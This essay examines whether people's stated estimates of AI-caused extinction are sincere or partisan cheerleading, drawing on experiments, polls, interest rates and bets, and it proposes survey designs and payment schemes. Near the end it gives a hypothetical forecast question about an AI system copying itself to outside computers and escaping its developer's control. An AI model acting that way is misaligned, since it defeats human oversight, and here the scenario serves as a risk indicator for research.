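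Bullock and colleagues thought their findings should ease worries about democracy, since Democrats and Republicans may agree about the facts more than they admit. In his Econlib post, Caplan argues that real elections are more like the unpaid condition than the paid one. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a voter who indulges her bias gets the same government as she would have got by thinking carefully. He concludes that it hardly matters for the quality of democracy whether partisan bias is insincere or irrational.

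An experiment by Andrea Robbett and Peter Matthews, which Malka and Adelman describe, supports Caplan's point. Every participant could earn money for correct answers to political questions. Some answered alone, while others voted in groups and were paid only if a majority chose the correct answer. The partisan gap was about 5 percentage points among people who answered alone and about 13 points among voters. Voters were also 12 points less likely to give a correct answer that was unwelcome to their party.

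Bullock and colleagues' model can explain the difference. Suppose Ruth puts the chance of "worse" at 30%, has a taste for cheering of 0.5 and can earn a payment of 1. When she answers alone, she says "better", because she would misreport only if her taste for cheering were at least 0.8. Now suppose she votes in a group, and her vote decides the outcome one time in ten. The payment now gives her a tenth of the incentive, so the threshold falls to 1.1 × 0.4 = 0.44 and she votes for "worse". In a national election, her chance of deciding the outcome is so small that the threshold is practically 0.4, the same as in an unpaid survey.

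The 2026 reanalysis argues, in reply to Malka and Adelman, that people who do not believe a claim should not count as believers just because they act as a believer supposedly would. The reply is convincing about what a factual question should measure. Asking Ruth which party she supports would probably predict her vote better than asking her about unemployment, but it would not reveal what she thinks happened to unemployment.

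Which answer is more useful depends on the purpose. An economist who wants to know whether people noticed the economic recovery has reason to remove the cheering, but a campaign manager who wants to predict votes does not. Similarly, a person's stated chance that AI will cause human extinction might predict their support for strict AI laws quite well, even if they would give a different number after careful thought.

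### Household budgets after an election

Spending is in one respect a better test than voting, because a family that wrongly expects hard times bears the consequences itself. In *Seeing the Economy through Colored Glasses*, a Bank of Canada working paper, Koh, Monninger and Wang (2026) compared what people expected for the country with what they expected for themselves, using American surveys covering twelve presidential elections from 1980 to 2024.

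Expectations about national unemployment shifted with the party that won the presidency. Relative to Democrats, Republicans lowered their stated chance that it would rise, by about 7 percentage points after the 2016 election and about 11 after the 2024 election. After the 2020 election, Democrats lowered theirs by about 8 points relative to Republicans. People's stated chance of losing their own job barely changed. Koh and colleagues found only weak evidence of a partisan shift in that measure, and only after the 2024 election.

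Spending did not follow the national forecasts either. Around the 2016 and 2020 elections, Koh and colleagues found no partisan change in the growth of household spending or in the share of households making a large purchase. They also put the shifts in expectations into a standard model of household spending. If people had thought their own risk of unemployment had changed as much as their national forecasts implied, their spending would have changed much more than it did. The smaller shifts in expectations about their own jobs implied spending changes close to the actual ones.

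The surveys rarely recorded which party people supported, so Koh and colleagues inferred it from characteristics such as age, education and region. In a sample where they could check, they were right only about 57% of the time. Such errors make every partisan difference look smaller and could hide a small one in spending. But large swings in expectations for the country still showed up with the same labels, so mislabelling does not easily explain why expectations about people's own jobs stayed steady.

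These results could mean that people were merely cheering when they talked about the national economy or, as Koh and colleagues propose, that spending depends mainly on what people expect for themselves. A nurse who sincerely expects a recession may still feel sure of keeping her job, and so have no reason to put off buying a car. Investments in shares depend more directly on the national economy, and Koh and colleagues cite research in which partisan differences in belief did affect people's portfolios. They also cite an Australian study in which changes in sentiment led to changes in purchases of durable goods.

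Behavior during the pandemic matched stated beliefs more closely. Allcott and colleagues found that payment did not narrow the partisan gap in predictions of COVID-19 cases. Using mobile phone location data, they also found that people in Republican counties kept less distance from others than people in Democratic counties did, even after controlling for other likely causes.

But people can also act expressively when they have something to lose. A Republican who thought the virus dangerous might still have gone to a crowded restaurant to show his opposition to the restrictions. Malka and Adelman suggest that many of the people who stormed the US Capitol in January 2021 were acting out their political identity more than trying to change the election result. Like payments for accuracy, the risk of a loss makes cheering less attractive but doesn't rule it out.

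### What interest rates reveal about fear of AI

People who expect humanity to die out soon have less reason to save. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, use this idea to infer what investors expect from AI. Suppose Walt would normally lend $100 for a year in return for $101, after inflation. If he thinks there is a 2% chance that AI will kill everyone within the year, he will want about $103, because the repayment will be worthless to him if that happens. If most lenders agree with him, real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates will rise by about 2 percentage points.

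Rates should also rise if people expect AI to make them rich, because they would rather borrow and spend now. High rates could therefore reflect hope or fear, while low rates should mean that investors expect neither great wealth nor extinction. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either AI was unlikely to transform the world in that time or markets were badly wrong about how soon it would.

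Interest rates are less useful for judging whether ordinary people mean what they tell pollsters. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, which would raise rates by only about a third of a percentage point. An increase that small is hard to detect among the other things that move rates. In Chow and colleagues' data, changes in expected economic growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in changes in real rates. People with a lot of money to lend also have the most influence on rates, and they may not be the people who tell pollsters that they fear extinction.

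Long-term interest rates have since risen, but a Reuters columnist suggested that the cause might be companies' huge spending plans for AI, which increase the demand for capital whether or not anyone expects a disaster.

Economists also disagree about whether expectations of AI raise or lower interest rates. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 releases of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields on US government bonds fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities. Under a simple version of the standard theory, investors might have lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points per release. An "extreme outcome" here could be either extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters. Investors might instead have expected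 slightly slower growth in consumption. Andrews and Farboodi say they cannot tell from their data which of these or several other explanations is correct.

Some people may even save more because they expect AI to transform the economy. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) models households whose share of AI labour depends on their wealth, so they have a reason to save before the AI arrives. In another model, by Caleb Maresca, the safe interest rate falls almost to zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). If these models are right, someone who saves heavily may still sincerely expect AI to transform the economy.

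### Expecting to die and saving less

Studies of individuals give clearer evidence that people act on their expectations about death. Chow and colleagues review several of them. In Malawi, people saved more and invested more in education where a new AIDS treatment had lengthened lives. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which reduces life expectancy to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. In an American survey, people pessimistic about their own survival saved less, even after researchers adjusted for income, attitudes to risk and cognitive ability.

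People who estimate the chance of AI extinction for a pollster have less definite information than Huntington's carriers, who had a test result and knew roughly what it meant for them. The closest parallel in Chow and colleagues' review is the fear of nuclear war. In a comparison of 19 wealthy countries in the 1980s, countries where people saw a higher risk of nuclear war tended to save less. The comparison cannot show that fear reduced saving, since the countries differed in many other ways.

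Bruce Russett and Joel Slemrod compared people's expectations of nuclear war with their saving, using a 1990 survey of 431 Americans. Chow and colleagues write that people who saw a higher risk of nuclear war saved more, which would contradict their theory that fear of war reduces saving. This looks like a slip, because the title of Russett and Slemrod's 1993 article, "Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings", suggests that people who feared war less saved more. Even this link would not prove that Americans were acting on their stated fears, because cautious people might save more and also give different answers about war.

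### Why doing nothing proves little

A woman who tells a pollster that there is a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within 30 years can mean it and still pay into her pension. By her own estimate, there is a 90% chance that AI will not wipe out humanity before she needs the money. In a simple textbook model, that risk would lead someone who would otherwise split her money equally between the present and retirement to set aside 47% instead of 50%. Researchers would struggle to detect such a small change among all the other reasons people have for saving more or less. Her lack of insurance against extinction isn't evidence that she doesn't mean it either, since nobody would be left to collect on the policy.

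Her failure to do anything about the risk is even weaker evidence. Suppose she could reduce the chance of extinction by one in a billion by leaving her job to work on AI safety for a year. If she values her own life at $10 million, the reduction is worth one cent to her. It would still be worth one cent if she put the chance of extinction at 50%, because the benefit depends on how much she can change the risk, not on how large the risk is. Across eight billion people, the same reduction would save eight lives on average, so a very altruistic person might change careers. If she doesn't, she may be less altruistic than that, or doubt that her work would help.

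Her opinion about AI has so little effect on what happens to her that, much like Caplan's voter, she has little reason to check it. Her inaction therefore does not show either that she misreported her opinion or that she thought carefully before giving it.

People's behavior reveals more about their beliefs when they state very high probabilities. If a man says that extinction within ten years is 90% likely but saves as much as his colleagues for a retirement 30 years away, it is reasonable to doubt that he believes the number. But he may be saving out of habit, or because his employer deducts the money automatically.

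Researchers who compare the risk people report with how much they save would also need to ask which catastrophe people have in mind. Someone who expects extinction has a reason to save less, but someone who expects a collapse with survivors may want to store food, buy land or save more. If a survey combined the two groups under "AI catastrophe", researchers might find no link between fear and saving even if everyone were acting on what they said.

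## Whether AI catastrophe gives people a side to cheer for

People can cheer for their side in a survey only if they associate one of the answers with it. Ruth could cheer by saying "worse" because she saw it as the Democratic answer. The findings about partisans therefore apply to questions about AI catastrophe only if people know which answer their side would want.

When supporters of different parties answer differently, that is a first clue that they are cheering, but not proof. If they give the same answers, either few people are cheering or both sides are cheering for the same answer.

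### How the parties' answers changed

In Pew surveys from 2021 and 2023, Republicans were about 15 percentage points more likely than Democrats to say they were more concerned than excited about AI, but by 2025 the parties were level, as Tech Brew (2025) reported.

The parties already had similar views on extinction from AI in 2023. A YouGov poll covered in WIOD's *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth* (2023) found that about three-quarters of both parties thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. In another 2023 poll, YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were "that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 19% said "very" and 27% "somewhat".

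The partisan gaps were still small when YouGov (2026) asked in early May 2026 whether AI was developing too fast, and when YouGov (2026) asked a similar question about three weeks later. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) reported that perceptions of AI's risk to society were almost identical across parties. But about 85% of each party saw at least some risk, so that question left little room for a gap.

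In September 2026, Democrats were clearly more worried on several questions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults that asked about the chance of advanced AI destroying humanity and compared people who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with those who had voted for Donald Trump. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives the shares who called AI's risks "very serious". *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports on a poll of 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development by AP-NORC, a research center run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. Another poll, *Trump and AI* (2026), asked 1,007 likely voters whether they put safety or innovation first.

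| Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI could threaten the existence of the human race | YouGov, 2023 | 75% | 78% | −3 |
| More concerned than excited about AI | Pew, 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| AI is developing too fast | YouGov, 9–11 May 2026 | 77% | 68% | 9 |
| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, 29 May–1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | 5 |
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 |
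| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity | Politico, September 2026 | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | 10 |
| Safety comes before innovation | *Trump and AI*, 15–16 September 2026 | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, 18–21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | About 75% | About 50% | About 25 |

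The gaps in the table aren't directly comparable with the average gap in the 44 pooled studies, which was about 19% of the scale. Those studies averaged over every possible answer, while the table counts only the share giving one particular answer. So although two of the table's gaps are larger than 19 points, they don't show that AI is now as partisan as the topics in those studies. On the AP-NORC question, suppose "too fast" counts as 1, "about right" as 0.5 and "too slow" as 0. If everyone who didn't say "too fast" said "about right", Democrats would average 0.875 and Republicans 0.75, a gap of 12.5% of the scale. The true gap is probably a little wider, because 8% of all respondents said "too slow" and more of them may have been Republicans than Democrats.

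The gap on extinction itself is about half the size typical of the partisan studies, if "at least moderate" concern is coded as 1 and anything less as 0. In a poll of that size, a 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 5 points. YouGov found a similar gap when it asked about technology in general, with 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans concerned that any technology would end the human race. Some of the difference over AI may therefore come from a broader difference in how the parties feel about technology.

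Harris and Trump voters were also equally likely to choose the Politico poll's most alarming answer, that AI was "almost certain" to be able to destroy humanity. Overall, 17% of respondents chose it. In Rholes and Wabitsch's inflation survey, by contrast, the most extreme forecasts came mainly from supporters of the party out of power. If many Harris voters were exaggerating the danger to make a political point, they should have chosen "almost certain" more often than Trump voters did. They could still have been exaggerating by a single step on the answer scale.

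The share of Democrats saying AI was moving "too fast" stayed at around three-quarters between May and late September, while the share of Republicans saying so fell from about two-thirds to half. Part of that fall may reflect the change of pollster. On extinction, by contrast, concern has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and hardly changed among conservatives, according to the YouGov figures given earlier.

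A fall in the number of Republicans who say "too fast" need not mean that they think AI is safer. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Trump's voters in particular want to stay ahead of countries such as China. In the same poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters wanted to pause AI development, a wider gap than on how dangerous AI is. As with defense spending under Reagan, the parties seem to disagree more about what to do than about the facts. They hardly disagree about the aim of keeping AI under human control. About 8 in 10 adults, including most people in both parties, told AP-NORC that it was at least very important for the government to ensure this.

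### Party leaders take positions

By September 2026, party leaders had begun to give their supporters different answers about AI catastrophe. A researcher at the AI company Anthropic resigned that month, saying that the biggest AI companies were "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed calls for a slowdown. Trump dismissed warnings about human extinction as a "HOAX", according to Newsroom America's *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026). *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump also blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers that he said wouldn't materialize. A Republican can therefore show support for Trump by giving a low chance of catastrophe in a survey.

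The Democrats' position was less definite. Basu describes Democrats in Congress as agreeing that the problem is urgent but disagreeing about the solution. Senator Bernie Sanders, who is aligned with the party, wanted to ban superintelligence, while Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a bipartisan committee to investigate AI. Several Republicans broke with Trump. Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", and Mike Rogers, the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, said that a warning from Anthropic's chief executive had convinced him of the need to slow down.

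Rogers lost in November. Gage (2026) reports in *The AI Factions*, a guide to the politics of AI, that a campaign network funded partly by Anthropic backed supporters of AI safety in both parties. The Democrats it backed won, while most of the Republicans lost. That may leave fewer Republicans in Congress to tell their voters that the danger is real. But the losses are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and Republicans of all kinds were losing.

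### Whether voters have noticed

Cheerleading also requires people to know where their party stands, and in September many Republicans didn't. Only 42% of Republicans in *Trump and AI* said that Trump put innovation ahead of safety, while 28% said he put safety first and 30% weren't sure. Republicans who think he puts safety first have no obvious reason to play down the danger to support him. When asked about his handling of AI policy, 42% of Republicans weren't sure whether they approved, although almost none were unsure about his performance as president.

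Democrats had a clearer target in Trump. In the same poll, 63% of them thought he put innovation first, and 86% disapproved of his AI policy. That disapproval may be expressive, since 95% disapproved of Trump overall and some may have judged a policy they knew little about by their view of him. Democrats can still cheer against Trump's position on AI without knowing their own party's. If Democrats are the ones cheering, that would fit the experiments on inflation and Argentina's election, where paying respondents mainly reduced pessimism about the other side.

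Neither party has made AI its own issue. In July, 51% of adults told the Pew Research Center (2026) that they agreed with neither party on AI policy. About 4 in 10 people in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party was better equipped to deal with it. When polls asked which party would do better, Democrats had a small lead in April (Fox News, 2026) and Republicans had a small lead in September (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

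Answers about AI look more partisan when the question concerns the government. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that, with a Republican in the White House, Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans of the government's ability to regulate AI. The economic questions showed similar reversals when the presidency changed hands. The parties also differ on autonomous weapons, with 52% of Republicans and 27% of Democrats comfortable with them in a Fox News poll. Asking about AI catastrophe right after questions about the government or the military may therefore produce more partisan answers than asking about it on its own.

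Liberals' concern could also have risen without any cheering. Engagious (2026), a consultancy, tested the argument that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had warned of them. Liberals found the argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not. If liberals trusted those warnings more, they may have sincerely raised their estimates. Party loyalty could still have influenced whom they trusted, as *The American Voter* would predict, but it would have changed their beliefs before they were surveyed. The test named company leaders rather than politicians, so it cannot show how people would respond to learning where their party stands.

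### Camps that are not parties

Some people may take a side on AI that has little to do with their party. Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, an advocacy group, divides the politics of AI into six factions. The "Tech Right" believes AI will bring abundance and regulation helps China. "AI Safety" believes advanced AI could be catastrophic and wants binding rules for the leading companies. "AI Populists" think the problem is who controls AI rather than the technology itself. The others are "AI Ethics", "MAGA Populists" and "Pragmatists".

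Members of these camps could have reasons to report a higher or lower chance of extinction than they believe. A supporter of faster development might give a low number because high ones encourage regulation, and someone who campaigns about extinction might give a high number to draw attention to it. Critics who think talk of extinction distracts from present harms, such as discrimination by automated systems, might also give a low number. They would then be cheering for the same answer as the Tech Right, with whom they agree about little else, and comparing the two groups' averages would show no gap.

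Gage shows that the camps are organized and funded. Political committees focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 midterm elections. The Tech Right provided $27.9 million of that, and AI Safety and AI Populist groups provided the rest. But donors and campaign staff are a tiny part of the population, and describing what factions believe doesn't show whether their members feel loyal to them.

People can hold the same set of opinions because they share a premise. Someone who thinks that superhuman AI will arrive soon and be hard to control has good reason to fear extinction and to want a pause. The two opinions would go together even if nobody thought of AI Safety as a team. A link between opinions that don't share a premise would be better evidence of group identity. For example, people who give a high chance of extinction might also give higher estimates of how much water data centers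 use. Researchers could also test whether people change their estimates after learning what their camp thinks, without hearing any new argument.

People who fear extinction from AI still disagree about strategy. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a dispute over whether to persuade companies to stop advancing AI or to help the most responsible ones stay ahead. That dispute makes it unlikely that people in AI Safety simply take all their opinions from the group. But group loyalty could still influence their answers about how likely extinction is, because both sides' arguments depend on the danger being serious.

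There is little sign that a large share of the public belongs to a camp built around the fear of extinction from AI. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Of all voters surveyed, 25% thought so but didn't list AI among their two most important issues, which leaves about 2% who thought so and did list it. People can sincerely fear something without making it a political priority, but people who saw that fear as part of their identity would probably have ranked AI higher.

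AI had become more prominent by November, when 56% of voters in one poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. Much of their concern may have been about electricity prices and local land rather than extinction. According to Gage, voters voted against data centers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Social groups also explain little about who worries about AI. Clearer Thinking, a website that publishes research on reasoning, found no detectable link between political alignment and overall concern about AI. Its statistical model explained only 8% of the variation in concern, and the only notable predictors were spirituality and being a woman. The model would explain this little if people's worries came from scattered impressions, but also if people belonged to camps that the survey didn't ask about.

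Dislike of AI companies is a more likely source of expressive answers because it is so widespread. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in these companies' leaders. A person could condemn them by saying that AI will probably kill everyone. If Democrats and Republicans did this equally often, their answers would exaggerate the danger without creating a partisan gap. Distrust could also push answers down. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents thought AI leaders were warning of extinction as a marketing stunt, and someone who believes that might give a low number to show he hasn't been fooled.

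### An experiment on AI catastrophe

The experiments that paid people for correct answers about the economy, elections and the pandemic can't show how much of the new partisan gap over AI is expressive, but researchers could find out with methods that don't require knowing the correct answer. They would ask Democrats and Republicans the same question: "What is the percent chance that AI will cause the death of every human being before 2100? Don't count disasters that some people would survive."

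A random half of the participants would first read a statement about the parties: "President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a hoax. Many Democrats in Congress say the warnings require urgent action." The other half would read nothing about politics. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign participants to one of three versions:

- The question alone.
- The question after an accuracy request: "Please answer as accurately as you can, even if you don't like the answer."
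- The question after some unasked questions: "Do you approve or disapprove of how each of these has handled AI: President Trump, Democrats in Congress, the leaders of AI companies?"

The explanations for the partisan gap predict different results:

| Explanation | Accuracy request | Unasked questions | Statement about the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misreporting | Narrows the gap | Narrow the gap | Widens the gap, but less for people who get the request or the unasked questions |
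| Congenial inference | Narrows the gap | Change little | Widens the gap, but less for people who get the request |
| Sincere disagreement | Changes little | Change little | May widen the gap, whether or not people get the request |

The statement could widen the partisan gap even if everyone answers sincerely, because some Republicans trust Trump's judgment and would lower their estimates on learning that he thinks the danger is a hoax. An accuracy request shouldn't undo that change, since they would believe the new number. If people want to cheer for their party but don't yet know its answer, the request and the unasked questions should have little effect in the half that reads nothing about politics and more in the half that reads the statement. That result would mean that today's answers are mostly sincere but could become expressive as the parties' positions become better known.

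The unasked questions carry their own risk because they name Trump, and a similar question in Fahey's experiment may have reminded Republicans of their loyalty to him. Everyone in the half that reads the statement has already seen his name, so any difference between the groups in that half is less likely to come from the reminder.

Researchers should also compare each party's average answer, not just the gap between the parties. If people in both parties exaggerate the chance of extinction to condemn AI companies, letting them condemn the companies first should lower both averages, but the gap might not change.

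The main practical difficulty is recruiting enough participants. With 12,000 people, each of the six groups would contain 1,000 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans. If answers within each party had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 5 points between two groups' partisan gaps. Honesty requests and unasked questions have typically reduced gaps by only about 2% of the scale. Averaging across the two halves would lower the detectable difference to about 4 points, still too large to detect a reduction of that size. Researchers could improve on this by asking the same people the same question several weeks earlier and measuring how much each answer changed, but only if people's answers were fairly stable.

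The same design could test loyalty to AI camps. Researchers would recruit people who work on AI or write about it, ask which camp they belong to, and replace the statement about the parties with one giving the typical estimates of people who fear extinction and those who think the fear is a distraction. It would help to ask beforehand how strongly they identify with their camp, for instance whether criticism of it feels like a personal insult. If the statement moves the people who say yes toward their camp's estimate, and a request for accuracy moves them back, shared reasons alone would not explain their original answers.

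## Why extinction forecasts cannot be paid for, and what could replace payment

Paying for correct answers has reduced partisan gaps more than asking respondents to be honest or giving them a separate question in which to express their partisan feelings, so payment would be useful for questions about extinction too. But if researchers promised to pay for accurate forecasts once the outcome was known, only survivors could collect, so everyone would do best to say that extinction is impossible, whatever they believed.

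### What survivors would earn

When the answer to a question is a percentage, researchers can pay by a proper scoring rule, a formula under which a person who wants the highest expected payment states the probability he or she believes. A common one is the quadratic rule. Someone who states a probability q earns 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. If she believes the probability is p, her expected payment is

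p × [1 − (1 − q)²] + (1 − p) × (1 − q²).

As q rises, the first part grows at a rate of 2p(1 − q) and the second shrinks at a rate of 2q(1 − p). The two rates are equal when q = p, so an honest answer earns the most on average. For example, someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of rain tomorrow expects to earn 0.91 if she says 10% and 0.90 if she says zero.

If the event is human extinction, nobody collects the first part. Her expected payment is then

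(1 − p) × (1 − q²),

which is highest at q = 0, whatever p is. Someone who believes there is a 10% chance of extinction expects 0.891 if she says so and 0.90 if she says zero. At a 50% chance, honesty earns 0.375 and denial earns 0.50.

Changing the payment formula would not solve the problem. If only survivors get paid, someone who puts the chance of extinction at p expects to receive 1 − p times the payment for their answer. That factor is the same whatever they answer, so the most profitable answer is the same for an optimist and a pessimist, and researchers cannot learn from it what either believes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 payment schemes, makes the same point with the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely their firm is to go bankrupt. A bankrupt firm can't pay the employee, so she does best to report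 no risk.

This kind of payment could also seem to work when it hadn't. Suppose Democrats put the chance of extinction at 20% on average and Republicans at 10%, and payment moves both averages close to zero. The partisan gap would almost disappear, as we would expect if payment had stopped people from cheering for their party, but the answers would no longer show people's sincere estimates.

The same problem affects forecasters' reputations. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, show that judging forecasters only on the extreme events that occurred can discredit skilful ones. The selection is reversed for extinction forecasts, which people can judge only if extinction hasn't happened.

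### Disasters that leave someone to pay

A catastrophe with survivors causes less trouble. Suppose the question is whether an engineered epidemic will kill at least one person in ten, and a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance. If she has a chance s of being alive and able to use the money after the epidemic, and is sure to collect otherwise, the quadratic rule pays her most for stating

q = p × s / (p × s + 1 − p).

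| Chance of collecting after the catastrophe | Most profitable answer if she believes 10% |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 1.1% |
| 0% (extinction) | 0% |

The distortion is less than one percentage point for an epidemic that 90% of people survive. It would be much larger for a collapse that left few survivors or made money worthless.

The bigger difficulty with survivable disasters is delay. Waiting reduces the value of the payment equally whether or not the disaster happens, so an honest answer still earns the most, but the reward is smaller. If $10 in 2060 is worth 50 cents to someone today, she has little reason to think hard about her answer. Some people do accept long waits. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan, the economist who blamed weak incentives for political irrationality, describes a bet that pays Karnofsky, a co-founder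 of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, $5,000 if AI dramatically changes the world economy by the end of 2044.

Proper scoring rules also assume that people care only about the average payoff. Under the quadratic rule, people who dislike risk tend to move their answers towards 50%, according to research described in *Tailored proper scoring rules elicit decision weights*. A cautious person who believes the chance of extinction is 3% might therefore give a higher number, even if the researchers were certain to pay.

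### Paying the pessimist first

Nobody could collect on a bet after extinction, but one way around this is to pay the person who fears it in advance. In January 2017, Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could destroy humanity (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface then, even if only a few have survived a collapse.

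To work out what accepting such a bet reveals, let d be the value today of a dollar in 2030, assuming that the world survives. The $100 is worth $100, and the expected cost of repayment is 200 × d × (1 − p). A person who cares only about the money accepts if the former is at least as large as the latter, which requires

p ≥ 1 − 100 / (200 × d).

If d is 0.7, the person must put the chance of extinction at 29% or more to accept the money. If d is 0.5, the minimum is 0%, because an impatient person would accept the money as an ordinary loan. Caplan similarly calculated that he could double his money by 2030 if real interest rates were 5.5%, so he saw the deal mainly as a bet that rates would stay below that.

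The economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how the bet differed from any other loan, since a mortgage would also go unpaid if the world ended. His objection also makes it harder to infer anything from people's refusal to take such bets. A pessimist who can borrow from a bank at 3% above inflation should prefer that loan to Caplan's money, even if she is certain that everyone will die.

The lowest chance of extinction that would make a bet worth accepting depends heavily on the time until repayment. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a bet in which Caplan pays Greg Colbourn $250, and Colbourn will owe him $500 after inflation if the world survives until the same date in 2030. This doubles Caplan's money in less than four years, compared with thirteen years for the older bet. The table shows the lowest chance for each bet, treating the newer one as lasting four years.

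| Yearly rate at which the person discounts future money | 2017 bet | 2026 bet |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5.5% | 0% | 38% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% |

Someone who did not fear extinction would accept the 2026 terms only if they were about as impatient as a credit-card borrower. Colbourn has said that artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years and would bring about a 90% chance of doom, so his bet is consistent with his stated views.

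Yudkowsky's bet is weaker evidence about his beliefs. He wrote in the comments on Caplan's post that he had lost two large bets in 2016, while Caplan kept winning. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's streak to save the world, and said the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance on my part". Another reader pointed out that the sum was trivial compared with either man's income.

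A public bet can also be a way of cheering. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger wager, and its comments discuss the "signalling value" of putting money behind a belief. Colbourn apparently agreed that publicity was part of the point, and thought a smaller sum would have had less impact. In Bullock and colleagues' model, publicity would increase c, the taste for cheering, along with the money at stake. Private bets would avoid this problem, but researchers can hardly expect thousands of anonymous survey participants to repay them in 2030.

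Researchers could avoid the need for repayment by offering each participant a choice between money now and money later. For a stated chance of extinction of up to 50%, they could pay 2q − q² immediately and 1 − 2q on the later date if humanity survives. With $10 at stake, the options would include these:

| Stated chance of extinction | Paid now | Paid later if humanity survives | Total value to a patient person who believes 10% |
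|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $10.00 | $9.00 |
| 10% | $1.90 | $8.00 | $9.10 |
| 30% | $5.10 | $4.00 | $8.70 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $0 | $7.50 |

A perfectly patient person would do best by answering honestly. But someone who discounts the later money by 30% would do best to state 37% if she believed 10%, and 30% if she thought extinction was impossible. Researchers could try to correct for this by measuring her patience separately, for example by asking how much money in 2030 she would accept instead of $10 now. But her answer would also reflect any fear that she won't live to receive the money, so it would show only the combined effect of impatience and fear. For extinction "before 2100", impatience would far outweigh fear.

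Caplan adds that he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the last years. As with saving, this is a reason to doubt only people who say extinction is very likely and close. Even they can borrow only as much as lenders allow.

### Warning signs that researchers can check

Researchers could instead pay for forecasts of earlier events that would make extinction more likely. They might ask, "Will a government confirm by the end of 2028 that an AI system copied itself to outside computers and escaped its developer's control for at least a week?" Participants could expect payment within a few years, and a proper scoring rule would reward honest forecasts. The experiments on inflation and Trump's return used short-run predictions in the same way.

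But to get from the warning sign to a catastrophe, a person also needs to judge how much the sign matters:

chance of catastrophe = chance of the sign × chance of catastrophe if it appears + chance of no sign × chance of catastrophe without it.

Imagine that Ruth and Walt are answering this question today, and that both give the sign a 60% chance when paid for accuracy. They differ only on the parts that nobody can check:

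| | Ruth | Walt |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the warning sign (paid) | 60% | 60% |
| Chance of extinction if it appears (unpaid) | 20% | 1% |
| Chance of extinction if it doesn't (unpaid) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Implied chance of extinction | 12.8% | 0.8% |

Payment has removed any cheerleading from the answers about the warning sign, but Ruth's implied chance of extinction is still 16 times Walt's. She may sincerely think that an escaped AI system would be very dangerous, or she may be using the unpaid questions to condemn AI companies.

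Researchers could learn a little more by asking Ruth again in 2029. If the sign had appeared by then, she should have raised her estimate of extinction to about 20%, unless she had learned something else in the meantime. If she still said 13%, her earlier answers were probably careless or expressive. Moving to 20% would show that she was consistent, but she could still be exaggerating.

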